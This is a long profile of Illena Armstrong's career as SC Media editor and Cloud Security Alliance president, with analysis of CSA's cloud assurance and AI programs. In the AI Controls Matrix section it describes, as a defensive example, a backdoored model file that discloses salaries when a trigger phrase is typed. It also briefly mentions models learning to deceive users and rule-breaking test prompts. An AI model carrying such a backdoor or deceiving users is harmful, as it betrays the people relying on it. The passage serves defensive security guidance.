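# Illena Armstrong: from SC Media editor to president of the Cloud Security Alliance

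## Editing SC Magazine and SC Media, 1998 to 2021

Illena Armstrong is president of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit membership organization that publishes security guidance and runs training and assurance programs. She took the post in 2021, after writing about information security for more than 20 years. She spent most of that time at SC Magazine, a trade publication later renamed SC Media.

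SC's main readers were chief information security officers (CISOs) and the technical teams under them. A CISO is the executive responsible for protecting an organisation's data and systems. CISOs set security rules for staff, run the team that watches for break-ins, decide how to respond when one happens, and explain to the rest of management how much risk remains. They also buy a lot of antivirus software, firewalls and monitoring tools, mostly from outside vendors, and have to choose among these products before any real attack has shown which ones work.

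That buying funds security trade publications. Readers come for news, product reviews and conferences where they can meet their peers, and vendors pay to reach those readers. Vendors buy ordinary advertising, sponsor events and pay for space to publish their own writing. Security Magazine, another title in the field, defines its "Sponsored Content" as a paid section for which the advertiser supplies the text. *Free Cybersecurity Research, Whitepapers, Reports*, a library on SC Media's current site, includes the vendor Skyhawk Security's descriptions of its own products.

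### From literature to technology reporting

In Northeastern University's profile *From Ernest Hemingway to cybersecurity*, Armstrong recalls moving from Florida to Boston to study. She received a master's degree in literature and education in 1998, stayed in the city and went straight to work as a newspaper and magazine reporter. *Illena Armstrong*, her official Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) biography, also lists work for consumer and business magazines and eldercare journals in New England and the southern United States. A job covering the growing business-to-business sector then led her into technology. "I was a total newb," she told Northeastern. While reporting on the security industry for SC, she met Jim Reavis, who founded CSA in 2009.

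Neither profile gives the year Armstrong joined SC. Her earliest dated work there is an April 2007 salary survey, which appears in SC Magazine's list of its own prizes, but "more than 20 years" of security writing before 2021 would mean she began covering the subject in about 2000. She signed a column in autumn 2010 as editor-in-chief. SC credited her as "VP, editorial" on a column from early 2013 and in its 2014 award entries, and she still held that title in August 2019. Her title therefore changed from editor-in-chief to vice-president after autumn 2010, probably by early 2013.

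*Encryption and explication*, an SC Magazine column from autumn 2013, describes a small newsroom with a managing editor, an art director, a digital content coordinator and two reporters, plus outside contributors. Four more people worked on technology coverage and the SC Lab, which tested products, and a program director ran the SC Congress conferences. Armstrong almost certainly wrote the column, because it is about the search for a new executive editor and lists the senior staff without naming her.

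### What the columns argued

In 2014 the American Society of Business Publication Editors (ASBPE) gave SC a regional silver award for its editor's letter, based on two commentaries from February and August 2013. SC Magazine's list gives the months of the commentaries but not their titles. The February piece is probably a column on Aaron Swartz, an activist for open access to research who died by suicide on 11 January 2013 while facing federal charges. Prosecutors had accused him of using the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network to take millions of articles from JSTOR, a subscription library of academic journals. The indictment had 13 counts and carried a possible 35 years in prison.

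In *Of crime and punishment*, Armstrong compared that figure with the maximum sentences for other crimes, a comparison she took from an article by Ian Millhiser: 20 years for helping al-Qaeda develop a nuclear weapon and 10 for murder in the heat of passion. She granted that Swartz may have broken the law and "probably should have received some form of punishment". But she was offended by the "gross eagerness" with which prosecutors piled up charges, and she suspected they were motivated by political ambition or a wish to make an example of him.

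The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a maximum sentence is a poor guide to what a judge would actually impose. Armstrong reported that, according to Swartz's lawyer in the *Los Angeles Times*, prosecutors had said he could avoid trial by pleading guilty to every count and spending at least six months in prison. But the gap between six months and 35 years is arguably the pressure she was complaining about, so the detail supports her argument as much as it weakens it. She is less consistent about his death, writing that nobody can guess at another person's reasons for suicide but also that the prosecution "almost certainly contributed". She was asking SC's readers, who protect networks like MIT's for a living, to sympathise with a man accused of abusing one.

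The August winner is harder to identify. One candidate is SC Magazine's *Let's talk about Orwellian statehoods* (2013), written around June, just after Edward Snowden leaked classified documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). That timing would fit a July issue equally well. Armstrong probably wrote the piece, since the autumn staff column described "Orwellian" NSA behaviour as a recent favourite topic of its writer.

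The Snowden column focuses on the meaning of "collect". Officials had denied collecting data on everyone, and the columnist responded by citing the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The foundation explained that the Department of Defense counts data as collected only after someone has processed it into intelligible form and an employee has received it for use. Under that definition, the government could store people's messages and search them by keyword without having "collected" anything. The columnist contrasted this with the Fourth Amendment, which requires warrants of limited scope, and concluded that Snowden's motives were irrelevant and that the urgent task was to "test the constitutionality and legality of our own government's actions".

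Armstrong could also be very silly. In 2010 the rapper Snoop Dogg, born Calvin Broadus, joined the antivirus company Symantec in a campaign against cybercrime, and she welcomed it in SC Magazine's *Calvin Broadus against cybercrime*, a column full of his slang. She mentioned in it that she had once written an entire column in the voice of Yoda. She also made a practical argument. Many people still doubted that cybercrime really happened, she wrote, but mainstream papers were covering the campaign, and employees who learned a little from the coverage would make a security team's work slightly easier. Thorpe (2010), in the music column *The Big Hurt*, hoped the campaign was "the dumbest PR campaign I'll see for a while". Armstrong gave no evidence that celebrity publicity changes how employees behave, though she may not have felt she needed any for such a modest claim ("every little bit helps").

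### The awards

The Cloud Security Alliance says SC won more than 40 awards under Armstrong. SC's own list for 2008 to 2014 has 31 honours, including honourable mentions, and 16 of them name her. Nine of those, all from 2011 or earlier, name only her. She shared the other seven, all from 2014, with colleagues.

| Year | Awarding body | Honour | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | ASBPE, Northeast region | Bronze, original research | Salary Survey 2007 |
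| 2009 | ASBPE, Northeast region | Gold, original research | CEO Survey 2008 |
| 2009 | ASBPE, Northeast region | Two silvers, original research | Data-breach survey; Salary Survey 2008 |
| 2010 | ASBPE, Northeast region | Silver, editor's letter | February and May 2009 letters |
| 2010 | ASBPE, Northeast region | Bronze, individual profile | "CSO of the Year", on a chief security officer |
| 2010 | ASBPE, Northeast region | Bronze, original research | Data-breach survey, 2009 edition |
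| 2011 | MIN | Honourable mention, commentary | The Snoop Dogg column |
| 2011 | MIN | Honourable mention, profile | "CSO of the Year" |
| 2014 | ASBPE, Northeast region | Silver, editor's letter | February and August 2013 commentaries |
| 2014 | ASBPE, Northeast region | Silver, social media | Team entry |
| 2014 | ASBPE, regional and national | Gold at both levels, special-issue cover | Mobile security issue |
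| 2014 | ASBPE, national | Top 10 business website | SCMagazine.com |
| 2014 | Trade Association Business Publications International (TABPI) | Silver for website, silver for special-issue cover | SCMagazine.com; mobile security issue |

More than half of Armstrong's solo honours were for industry surveys on salaries, data breaches and chief executives' opinions. The opinion columns are livelier but won fewer honours. Most of SC's 31 honours came from ASBPE's Northeast regional contest, which has a smaller field than the national one, although SC won ASBPE's national Magazine of the Year in 2010 in the under-$2 million category. In 2019, Cyber Defense Magazine, another trade title, named Armstrong one of its top 25 women in cybersecurity.

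### Editorial work and vendor money

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Armstrong ran all content strategy and played "a key leadership role" in SC's commercial growth. She worked with sales colleagues to launch research products, custom offerings and awards programs. This was a large commercial role for an editor whose staff also reviewed potential advertisers' products.

Some publishers forbid mixing editorial and commercial work. RELX, a large publishing group, commits in its *Principle of Editorial Independence* (2015) to keeping editorial decisions "completely separate from our commercial interests". Trade publications are often less strict. *Navigating the blurred lines between commercial and editorial teams*, a guide for editors, describes growing pressure on newsrooms to help bring in revenue, and the editor of The Media Leader, which covers the media business, wrote that many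 trade publications let companies publish their own material. By those standards, Armstrong's combination of editorial and commercial roles was probably not unusual. SC also had a separate publisher, David Steifman, by 2019, so she was not solely responsible for the commercial side.

SC described itself as independent. In the autumn 2013 column, the writer promises readers "the most up-to-date and independent insight there is". The writer also welcomes a new head of marketing for SC's "editorial and commercial products" and reports that the executive editor, Dan Kaplan, is leaving to manage digital content at Trustwave, a security vendor. CyberRisk Alliance (2019), the company that bought SC that year, called SC's product reviews "distinctive and independent" and claimed that executives used them to decide what to buy. Neither claim comes with an account of who chose the products for review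 or what happened when an advertiser's product did badly.

The lab is better evidence of independence. It had its own staff, and the magazine's technology editor, Peter Stephenson, was also chief security officer of Norwich University, which made him a customer for such products as well as a reviewer of them. TABPI's *SC Magazine (Silver)*, on an award that Stephenson and Armstrong shared with three colleagues, quotes judges who praised the review section's star ratings and recommendations. The judges assessed how well the section served a reader in a hurry and did not test whether the ratings were right. Readers had to take SC's word that vendors could not buy good reviews, though none of this shows that any vendor ever did.

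The SC Awards raise the same problem more sharply. SC ran the program in the United States and Europe, with an annual gala, and honoured companies and technologies as well as people. Trade awards commonly earn money from entry fees, dinner tables and sponsorship, and the companies hoping to win are often the ones a sales team wants as advertisers. (CSA itself won an SC Award in 2026, five years after Armstrong became its president.)

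### Women in IT Security and the institute fellowship

SC Magazine began a different sort of recognition program in 2014 with a special issue on women in the field. *2014 Women in IT Security* (2014) opens with a tracking study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that women's share of management posts in security rose from 8 percent in 2005 to almost 16 percent in 2013. The sample was small, between about 1,000 and 1,500 people depending on the year. The issue also covers sexual harassment and unequal pay, and profiles 22 women. Jessica Dillon, a software engineer interviewed for the issue, argued that people who give the usual "pipeline" explanation, that too few women enter technology, ignore the discrimination women face at the end of the pipeline.

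The program continued for years. The National Cyber Security Alliance's *SC Magazine’s Women in IT Security* announced that Kristin Judge, the nonprofit's director of government affairs, was one of five "influencers" in a later July issue. MITRE's *SC Media Honors Christina Liaghati* reports an award from the program's tenth year, by which time SC had new owners. Armstrong's part in starting the program is uncertain. She was in charge of SC's content as vice-president for editorial in 2014, and CSA credits her with creating recognition programs, but neither SC nor CSA names her as the founder of this one.

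The Global Institute for Cybersecurity and Research, a nonprofit based at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, made Armstrong a fellow, probably in 2017 or 2018. SC Media's announcement is undated, but in it she refers to "almost 30 years" of SC's work, and SC marked its 30th anniversary in 2019. The institute supports groups through which companies share information about cyberattacks, and its fellows advise those groups. It chose Armstrong for her work in publishing and conferences rather than for technical research. Gene Fredriksen, who helped consider the first nominees and ran the credit unions' information-sharing group, added that she had urged him to finish his first book.

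### The sale of 2019 and Armstrong's successor

On 5 August 2019 Haymarket Media sold SC Media to CyberRisk Alliance, a company founded nine months earlier by the media executive Doug Manoni and the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners. Haymarket's American arm wanted to concentrate on medical and marketing titles. SC Media consisted of the website, the magazine, a resource library and the events, and CyberRisk Alliance put its audience at more than 800,000. Haymarket kept running the British SC business in partnership with CyberRisk Alliance.

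Manoni praised SC's "high-quality editorial content" and "ever-expanding portfolio of digital marketing services", a fair description of what he had bought. Armstrong's statement was similarly corporate in tone and very different from the columns. She looked forward to "the addition of further resources and investment" and promised security professionals more "robust, independent and pragmatic" products.

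Within three months, on 28 October, CyberRisk Alliance (2019) announced John Whelan's appointment to the new post of president of SC Media and of InfoSec World, a conference it had bought that February. Whelan came from the media arm of HIMSS, a health-technology association, and took full operating responsibility for both businesses.

Armstrong left for CSA, becoming its president in 2021, and Jill Aitoro took over editorial leadership at SC. Aitoro had covered cybersecurity for more than 15 years, mostly from the government and defence side. She held the existing title of editor in chief and the broader one of editorial director of the parent company. In *Editor's note*, she told readers that reporting the latest breach was not enough and that SC would explain what each breach meant for their work, and she asked them to write in with complaints.

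## Becoming president of the Cloud Security Alliance, 2021 onward

Armstrong came to CSA in 2021 through its co-founder, Jim Reavis, whom she knew from her reporting. According to Northeastern University, she saw the presidency as a chance to keep educating the people who develop and run cloud services, meaning storage, software and computing power that customers rent instead of running on their own machines. SC and CSA both publish research and hold events for security professionals, so some of the work was already familiar to her.

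The month she took office is less certain. *Safeguarding our Digital Transformation Together*, an undated article Armstrong signed as president, lists the July 2021 attack on the software company Kaseya among recent incidents, so she was probably in office by that autumn.

The article is more or less a case for CSA's existence. Armstrong argued that organisations had moved quickly to cloud services during the pandemic to support remote staff. According to the research firm Gartner, about 70 percent of those already using the cloud planned to spend more on it. Security teams needed new skills to keep up, and the labour-market analysis firm Burning Glass Technologies expected cloud security to be the second-fastest-growing cybersecurity skill over the next five years. Armstrong concluded that employers had to invest in training and that companies, governments and bodies like CSA had to share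 guidance.

CSA sells the kind of training she was recommending, though that does not make the shortage less real. She also cited a survey in which about 90 percent of IT practitioners said the cloud had let them protect data better "and/or more cost-efficiently". This is weak evidence that the cloud improved data protection, because respondents who had only saved money could have agreed.

### Members, volunteers and money

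CSA was 12 years old when Armstrong became president. In her 2021 article she counted more than 400 corporate members, some 100,000 individual members and over 100 local chapters. Northeastern's 2026 figures are 500 corporate members and 250,000 individual members. Corporate membership grew by up to a quarter in about five years, while individual membership grew to about two and a half times its 2021 size. The individual figure is less meaningful, since people can join a body like this and never do anything for it. Demand for cloud security also rose throughout, so it is hard to say how much of the growth was due to Armstrong.

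Volunteers write much of CSA's guidance in working groups, each covering one subject. A group on containers and microservices, which are ways of building an application from small separate programs, had 343 members on five continents in 2021. Cloud Security Alliance's *All Articles* credits them with a third publication after 137 discussions, though probably far fewer than 343 people wrote it. The highest honour a volunteer can receive is CSA's fellowship, according to Cloud Security Alliance (2021). A few volunteers later join the staff. Erik Johnson volunteered on CSA's catalogue of cloud safeguards during a long career at the Federal Reserve, retired, and now consults for CSA as a senior research analyst, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Staff*.

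The Cloud Security Alliance raises money from companies through its membership and sales team, paid training, and event sponsorships. It reserves some programs for members, including its "Trusted Cloud Provider" scheme and a showcase for startups.

Vendors are as close to CSA as they were to SC. Armstrong's 2021 article cited research that CSA had done with AlgoSec, which sells network-security software. Of 17 blog posts that CSA listed from late August to mid-September 2021, 11 came from vendors, including Oracle, Entrust and Sysdig, and CSA labelled them as such. CSA calls itself vendor-neutral, which means that its guidance does not favour one company's product, but vendors can and do have a large part in the organisation.

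The board offers some counterweight. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Board and Executive Management* lists ten directors, including people from BlackRock, Procter & Gamble, the financial messaging network SWIFT and the United Nations' computing centre. These organisations are mostly buyers of technology. None of the ten directors is listed as working for Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

### From questionnaire to audit

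CSA's main products for cloud providers form a sequence. Suppose a hospital is considering using a company that stores payroll records for other businesses. The hospital needs to know whether its employees' records will be safe, but it cannot inspect the data centre itself.

The Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) gives both sides a common list of controls, which are specific safeguards that a company can put in place and an assessor can check, such as encrypting stored data or cutting off an employee's access when they leave. Version 4, from 2021, had 197 controls in 17 subject areas. A companion document, the Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), turns the controls into yes-or-no questions. The payroll company answers each one and states whether the company, its customer or both must carry out the control.

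One incident on Armstrong's 2021 list involved misconfigured Amazon storage that exposed residents' data from more than 80 American towns. Amazon secures the storage system, but the customer decides who may open the files. Truthful answers from Amazon to every question about its own controls would not have prevented the leak.

A completed questionnaire is evidence that the payroll company has taken a position on each control, but only weak evidence that its answers are right. The company might answer "yes" on encryption whether its system is careful or patchy.

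The company can then publish its answers in STAR, CSA's public registry. The hospital can compare several providers there without sending each one a questionnaire. Publication also makes lying riskier, because competitors and former employees can read the answers and a customer could cite a false one in a dispute, but the company is still assessing itself.

For stronger assurance, the company can hire an outside auditor, who examines records and tests whether the controls operate as described. If the audit goes well, the hospital learns that an independent assessor found the controls in place for the services and period covered. But the company may have changed its systems since or left its weakest service out of the audit, and even a well-run provider can suffer a break-in.

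The company being audited ordinarily chooses and pays the auditor, as in financial auditing. CSA trains STAR auditors and lists its certified auditors among its member-only programs, so it has a commercial tie to the firms whose judgement gives the registry its value. These incentives are a reason to read the audit report and check its scope rather than treat the listing as a guarantee. An audited listing is still much better evidence than a self-assessment.

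### Zero Trust and the certificates

CSA tests individuals as well as companies. Its Certificate of Cloud Security Knowledge (CCSK) covers cloud security in general, and its Certificate of Competence in Zero Trust (CCZT) covers one approach to it. Older networks often treated anyone who had got inside as safe. A Zero Trust system checks every request, whichever user or device it comes from, and grants only the access the task needs.

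Employers can take either certificate as a sign that the holder has learned the material, but neither shows whether the holder can apply it to a badly documented system during an attack.

Armstrong is broadly responsible for education at CSA, but other people built and run these two programs. Anna Campbell McKee, the director of training programs, oversees both certificates. Rich Mogull, now CSA's chief analyst, was the principal designer of the CCSK course. Volunteers also contributed, including Jason Rattos, a security director at the banking-software company Temenos, whom CSA names as a contributor to the Zero Trust exam.

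### President and chief executive

Reavis stayed on as chief executive when Armstrong became president, and CSA describes the division between their jobs only vaguely. The clearest formal difference is that both belong to management but only Reavis sits on the board of directors.

Two appointments in 2022 give some idea of how the CEO and president share the work. On 30 June, Cloud Security Alliance (2022) announced that John Kindervag, who had created the Zero Trust model while at the research firm Forrester, had become a security adviser to the "Offices of the CEO and President". Help Net Security's *John Kindervag joins Cloud Security Alliance as Security Advisor* reported that he would advise CSA on its Zero Trust strategy and join the steering committee of its Zero Trust Advancement Center. In August, Troy Leach, a former executive at the council that sets security standards for payment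 cards, became CSA's chief strategy officer. He had been advising CSA since March, and CSA said he would report to the same two offices.

Armstrong formally shared responsibility for strategy with Reavis, but Reavis spoke for the alliance in public. He welcomed both men in the announcements, which did not quote Armstrong, and Kindervag said he looked forward to assisting "Jim and his team". Chief executives usually welcome senior hires, so this is weak evidence about who chose them or who manages them from day to day.

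Northeastern describes Armstrong as leading CSA's efforts to educate cloud professionals through courses and research reports. That fits an editor's experience better than setting technical standards would. Most likely, Reavis sets the overall direction and Armstrong helps run the organisation, focusing mainly on education, publishing and outside relations. CSA also has a chief technology officer, a chief scientific officer and a chief customer officer who runs membership and sales.

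Armstrong described her approach to management in *Speed Data*, an interview with Megan Garza for Varonis, which sells data-security software. It probably dates from 2023 or early 2024, since CSA was approaching its 15th anniversary. Armstrong said she looks for commitment and creativity when hiring. She said security staff need technical skill, but that some valuable people in the field, herself included, "might not be ginormous tech-heads" and contribute a sense of how an organisation needs to change.

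She also told Garza that anyone who wants an executive job should "lead with empathy", and that honesty and humility matter more than expertise because a motivated person can learn the subject. Her own career supports this, at least for managers, but it is less convincing for an engineer who must configure storage correctly on the first day. Garza did not press her, and Armstrong gave no example of a hire or a difficult decision, so the interview is better evidence of her values than of how she manages.

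Armstrong also holds several outside posts, according to her Cloud Security Alliance biography. She is a fellow of the International Association of Certified ISAOs, whose member organisations share information about cyberattacks, and co-chairs its advisory board. She advises Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company that covers the security business. She also sits on the executive advisory board of the United Cybersecurity Alliance, which runs education programs meant to widen access to security jobs.

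### Post-quantum cryptography

The Cloud Security Alliance's (CSA's) cloud work in late 2026 includes a good deal on post-quantum cryptography. Much of today's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum algorithms use different problems, chosen to be hard for both. CSA has a working group that studies these algorithms and quantum key distribution, a way of delivering encryption keys that relies on physics instead of mathematics. In March 2022, during Armstrong's presidency, CSA started a public countdown clock to 14 April 2030, the date it set for when quantum computers might break existing encryption.

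Organisations use encryption in thousands of places and often have no list of them, which makes the work difficult in practice. A CSA guide for practitioners covers how to find and rank the data most at risk. The CSA ties that work to its Cloud Controls Matrix, so a company already using the matrix does not have to start again.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Post-Quantum Cryptographic Migration for Cloud-Native Zero-Trust Architectures* (2026), an April article, recommends that companies upgrade the services that manage their encryption keys before those that issue digital certificates, which verify a computer's identity. This order makes sense because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and wait until a quantum computer can decrypt it, but can't forge certificates until such a computer exists. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered the relevant key-management features only as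 previews in early 2026, so companies that followed the advice immediately would have been relying on unfinished products.

The Cloud Security Alliance published further posts through the autumn on key management, internet domain systems and the needs of defence contractors, and one on digital identity on 2 December. CSA presents them as the work of its working group and contributors, and Armstrong seems to be involved as president of the organisation that publishes them.

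That week the US National Security Agency said that AI developers had privately disclosed discoveries affecting current cryptography, a reason for urgency not reflected in the 2022 clock. American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies then called for a faster switch, as Kovacs reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to move quickly. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the discoveries. He suggested in a post that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Companies Tell Organizations To Migrate To Advanced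 Encryption ASAP* (2026).

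## The Alliance's AI programs, 2023 to 2026

On 12 December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, CSA launched its AI Safety Initiative with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It planned to write and openly share guidance on AI safety and security, starting with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. CSA also promised training, professional credentials and certification for organisations (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). Most of this was for customers who wanted to deploy AI legally and without accidents, although the announcement also mentioned preparing for "much more powerful AI systems".

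More than 1,500 experts had joined by the launch, which CSA called the most for any initiative in its history. Four working groups covered AI technology and risk, governance and compliance, controls, and the responsibilities of organisations that use AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) joined the wider coalition of experts but was not one of the five named partners, and its involvement did not make CSA's guidance government policy. CISA's director at the time, Jen Easterly, endorsed the project in the announcement, and a CISA employee, Christine Lai, sits on the project's leadership council.

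Caleb Sima, who had co-founded two security startups, chaired the initiative and spoke for it at the launch. Reavis has spoken for it most often in public since. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Initiative* page lists 12 members of the executive leadership council, which sets strategy, and six of them represent the five partner companies. Few people know the systems better than these six, but they also help direct guidance that customers will use to judge their employers' products.

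The same page lists Armstrong as one of the council's nine observers. Six of the nine, including Reavis, work for CSA, so "observer" seems to be mainly a category for CSA's own executives. The listing doesn't show how much of the work she did.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The initiative's main technical product is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a free spreadsheet of safeguards that CSA released in July 2025. It extends the Cloud Controls Matrix to AI systems. The first version had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247, also in 18 domains, plus a questionnaire of 320 questions.

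Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) listed the Model Security domain among the changes in version 1.1, but it was already in the first version, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), a post by a CSA research analyst. Model Security has 13 controls and is the only domain missing entirely from the cloud matrix. Judging by the size of the cloud matrix, about four-fifths of the AI matrix is probably cloud security. This overlap is partly justified, because AI models run on rented servers behind ordinary passwords, and an attacker can get in with a stolen administrator's login without knowing anything about machine learning.

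Each control has five labels. As Catteddu (2025), in *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix*, explained, they cover:

- whether the control is specific to AI, specific to the cloud or relevant to both
- who is responsible for it
- which layer of the system it protects, from the physical hardware to the data
- which stage of the system's life it applies to, from preparation to retirement
- which of nine threats it addresses, such as data poisoning, model theft or an insecure supply chain

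A security team can therefore filter the spreadsheet for, say, everything an application developer must do about model theft before deployment.

The second label matters most in practice, because several companies usually stand between an AI model and the person using it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles. A model provider trains the model, and a cloud service provider supplies the computers. An orchestrated service provider runs a platform that connects models to a business's systems. An application provider builds the product that people use, and an AI customer buys it. One company can hold several roles, as Google does when it trains models, rents out servers and sells finished applications.

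CSA also compared the matrix with five other sets of rules. These are two from standards bodies (Germany's AIC4 and the international ISO 42001), a certification for AI agents called AIUC-1, the EU's AI Act, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Bregkou's figures count how many of the 247 controls have an equivalent in each:

| Compared with | Full equivalent | Partial equivalent | No equivalent |
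|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST AI guidance | 18 | 119 | 110 |

The 85 in the table's EU row is the number of CSA controls that go beyond the Act. It doesn't show how many of the Act's requirements are missing from the matrix, which is what a company worried about a fine needs to know. A company could implement all 247 controls and still break the law. Catteddu promised in 2025 to add comparisons in the other direction "in the near future", but Bregkou's list of what comes with version 1.1 does not include them.

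### One control, from risk to evidence

Suppose the payroll company from the earlier example adds an assistant that answers employees' questions about their pay. It runs on a language model that another company trained, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. Someone with access to the storage could replace that file with an altered copy that behaves normally until a user types a certain phrase, then discloses other people's salaries. People using the assistant normally would probably never discover the swap.

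Control MDS-08, "Model Integrity Checks", addresses this risk with checksums. A cryptographic hash function turns the model file into a short string of characters, the checksum. The same file always produces the same checksum, and changing even one number in the file changes the checksum. With a strong function, nobody can feasibly build an altered file that produces the original checksum. The company stores the checksum when it knows the model is sound, recalculates it later and compares the two. The control requires this check at least once a year, depending on the risk, and whenever the model changes hands.

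Several companies share the work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) instruct the model's developer to record a new checksum and version number after every change, and to keep the records securely, for example in a log that nobody can edit. The payroll company checks the file before putting it into service and during operation. The guidelines do not list the company that rents out the servers among those sharing this control. Other controls apply to that company, such as limiting and logging administrators' access and keeping customers' stored models separate, which make the swap harder to carry out.

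An auditor reviewing the developer under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) confirms that the hash function is strong, that a checksum is stored for every released version, and that someone compared checksums after each transfer. The auditor also examines who can change the stored checksums, because an attacker who can alter both the model and its checksum could make a tampered model pass the check. At the payroll company, the auditor reviews the results of past checks and the plan for handling a failed check.

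This control is good and takes little effort, but it leaves gaps. A yearly check could miss a swapped model for months. The next control on the list, MDS-09, helps by requiring the company to verify a digital signature every time it loads the model from storage. Many application developers never receive the model file because they send questions to the model developer's servers over the internet, so they have nothing to hash and must trust the model developer's checks. A checksum also proves only that the model has not changed, so it will still match if someone poisoned the training data or the model learned during training to deceive its users.

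Other controls deal with training and with attacks on the model. They mostly require companies to have a process, run tests and keep records. An auditor can confirm all of that without establishing that the model is safe.

The auditing guidelines also have some careless mistakes. In Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, the entry on model documentation repeats word for word the instructions for checking digital signatures, so an auditor who followed it would never look at the documentation. In the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, the entry on restricting which tools an AI agent may use consists of instructions about user consent and identity mapping. A competent auditor would notice both errors, but auditors are supposed to work from this text, and excessive permissions for agents are among the risks CSA warns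 about most.

### STAR for AI

STAR for AI applies the original STAR's approach to the AI matrix instead of the cloud matrix. At Level 1, a company answers the questionnaire about its own AI service and CSA publishes the answers. The company can also submit them to Valid-AI-ted, an automated service that scores them with AI and awards a badge for a passing mark. According to the Cloud Security Alliance announcement, the badge means that the answers met CSA's benchmarks for "completeness, clarity, and governance maturity". This kind of scoring can catch vague or missing answers, but it is much less likely to catch a false answer that is clear and complete.

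Level 2 has changed since CSA introduced it on 20 November 2025. It originally consisted of an ISO 42001 certificate from an accredited body, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score, according to CSA's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and reviews. An outside auditor therefore examined the company's management system, while a machine scored the company's own account of its specific safeguards.

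CSA now offers more routes to Level 2. Its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes Level 2 as an independent assessment that a company can add to ISO 42001, to the older security standard ISO 27001, or to both. Another route uses SOC 2, a type of audit report common among American technology companies. For the ISO routes, the auditor who did the certification must submit the paperwork, according to CSA's *Submission Guide*, published in October 2026. This is an improvement, but it also means that a Level 2 listing from 2025 may rest on less outside checking than one from late 2026, so customers should look at the date.

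Microsoft and the customer-service software company Zendesk were the first two organisations to reach Level 2. Vaiti (2025), in *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001*, called this "a major milestone in responsible AI" on Microsoft's own blog. Oracle later announced that its cloud business applications had also reached Level 2. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic, Zendesk and Sierra, which makes AI customer-service agents, had posted ISO 42001 certificates in the registry when STAR for AI launched. An ISO certificate was only one component of Level 2, so Anthropic's posting did not by itself mean that anyone had checked the company against CSA's matrix.

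The registry also recognises companies with the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported.

### TAISE and RiskRubric.ai

CSA developed the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) course and certificate with Northeastern University. In 2025 CSA described it, under a slightly different name, as training for professionals who need to manage AI risks, apply safety controls and lead responsible AI adoption. CSA planned to draw the curriculum from the initiative's working groups, so students learn much the same approach as the matrix. This is useful to employers who use the matrix, but it also makes the course partly an introduction to CSA's other products.

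In March 2026 CSA announced three more versions: one for executives, one for security staff who work with AI agents, and one for high school students, which it linked to a White House task force on AI education. It also announced a plan to certify AI agents through behavioural tests and "agent trust profiles". This will be harder than certifying people, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the certificate would then no longer describe the agent in use.

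The announcement of these plans reported more than 5,000 registrations for an online AI summit and over 30 research papers from the initiative (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). It did not include the number of people who had taken TAISE.

In September 2025, CSA and the security companies Noma Security, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security introduced RiskRubric.ai, which gives AI models letter grades from A to F. Each grade combines the model's scores for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The testing includes a review of the model's documentation and large numbers of prompts, some designed to make the model break its own rules.

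A small company with no testing team could use these grades to rule out a bad model quickly. They are less useful for deciding whether a finished product is safe. The payroll company could choose a model with an A and then give it access to every salary record, and the grade would stay the same. A single letter also hides trade-offs, since a model with strong privacy and weak security might get the same grade as one with weak privacy and strong security. The three partner companies sell AI security products, so they have a commercial interest in customers taking model risk seriously.

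### Awards and adoption

CSO, a trade publication for security executives, honoured CSA's AI work in 2025 and 2026, the second time for the matrix, according to CSA's STAR for AI page. TAISE won a 2026 SC Award from SC Media, Armstrong's former publication, though there is no evidence that the connection affected the result.

These awards are fairly weak evidence that the programs work. Judges of trade awards usually assess a written entry and would have had little chance to find out whether companies that use the matrix have fewer incidents or whether TAISE graduates do their jobs better. Virtualization Review's article is independent of CSA, but it describes the matrix from CSA's materials and does not test it.

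Adoption figures are also sparse. CSA's web page for the initiative reports more than 3,400 assessments of cloud providers in the STAR registry but gives no separate total for AI. The named adopters are mostly large companies with compliance departments, and two of them, Microsoft and Anthropic, helped launch the initiative. Nine companies, including Okta, Deloitte Consulting and Zscaler, had signed CSA's AI Trustworthy Pledge by July 2025, according to Catteddu. The pledge is voluntary and commits signatories to four broad principles on safety, transparency, ethics and privacy. Signing requires very little of a company, so the list is better evidence of goodwill than of changed behaviour.

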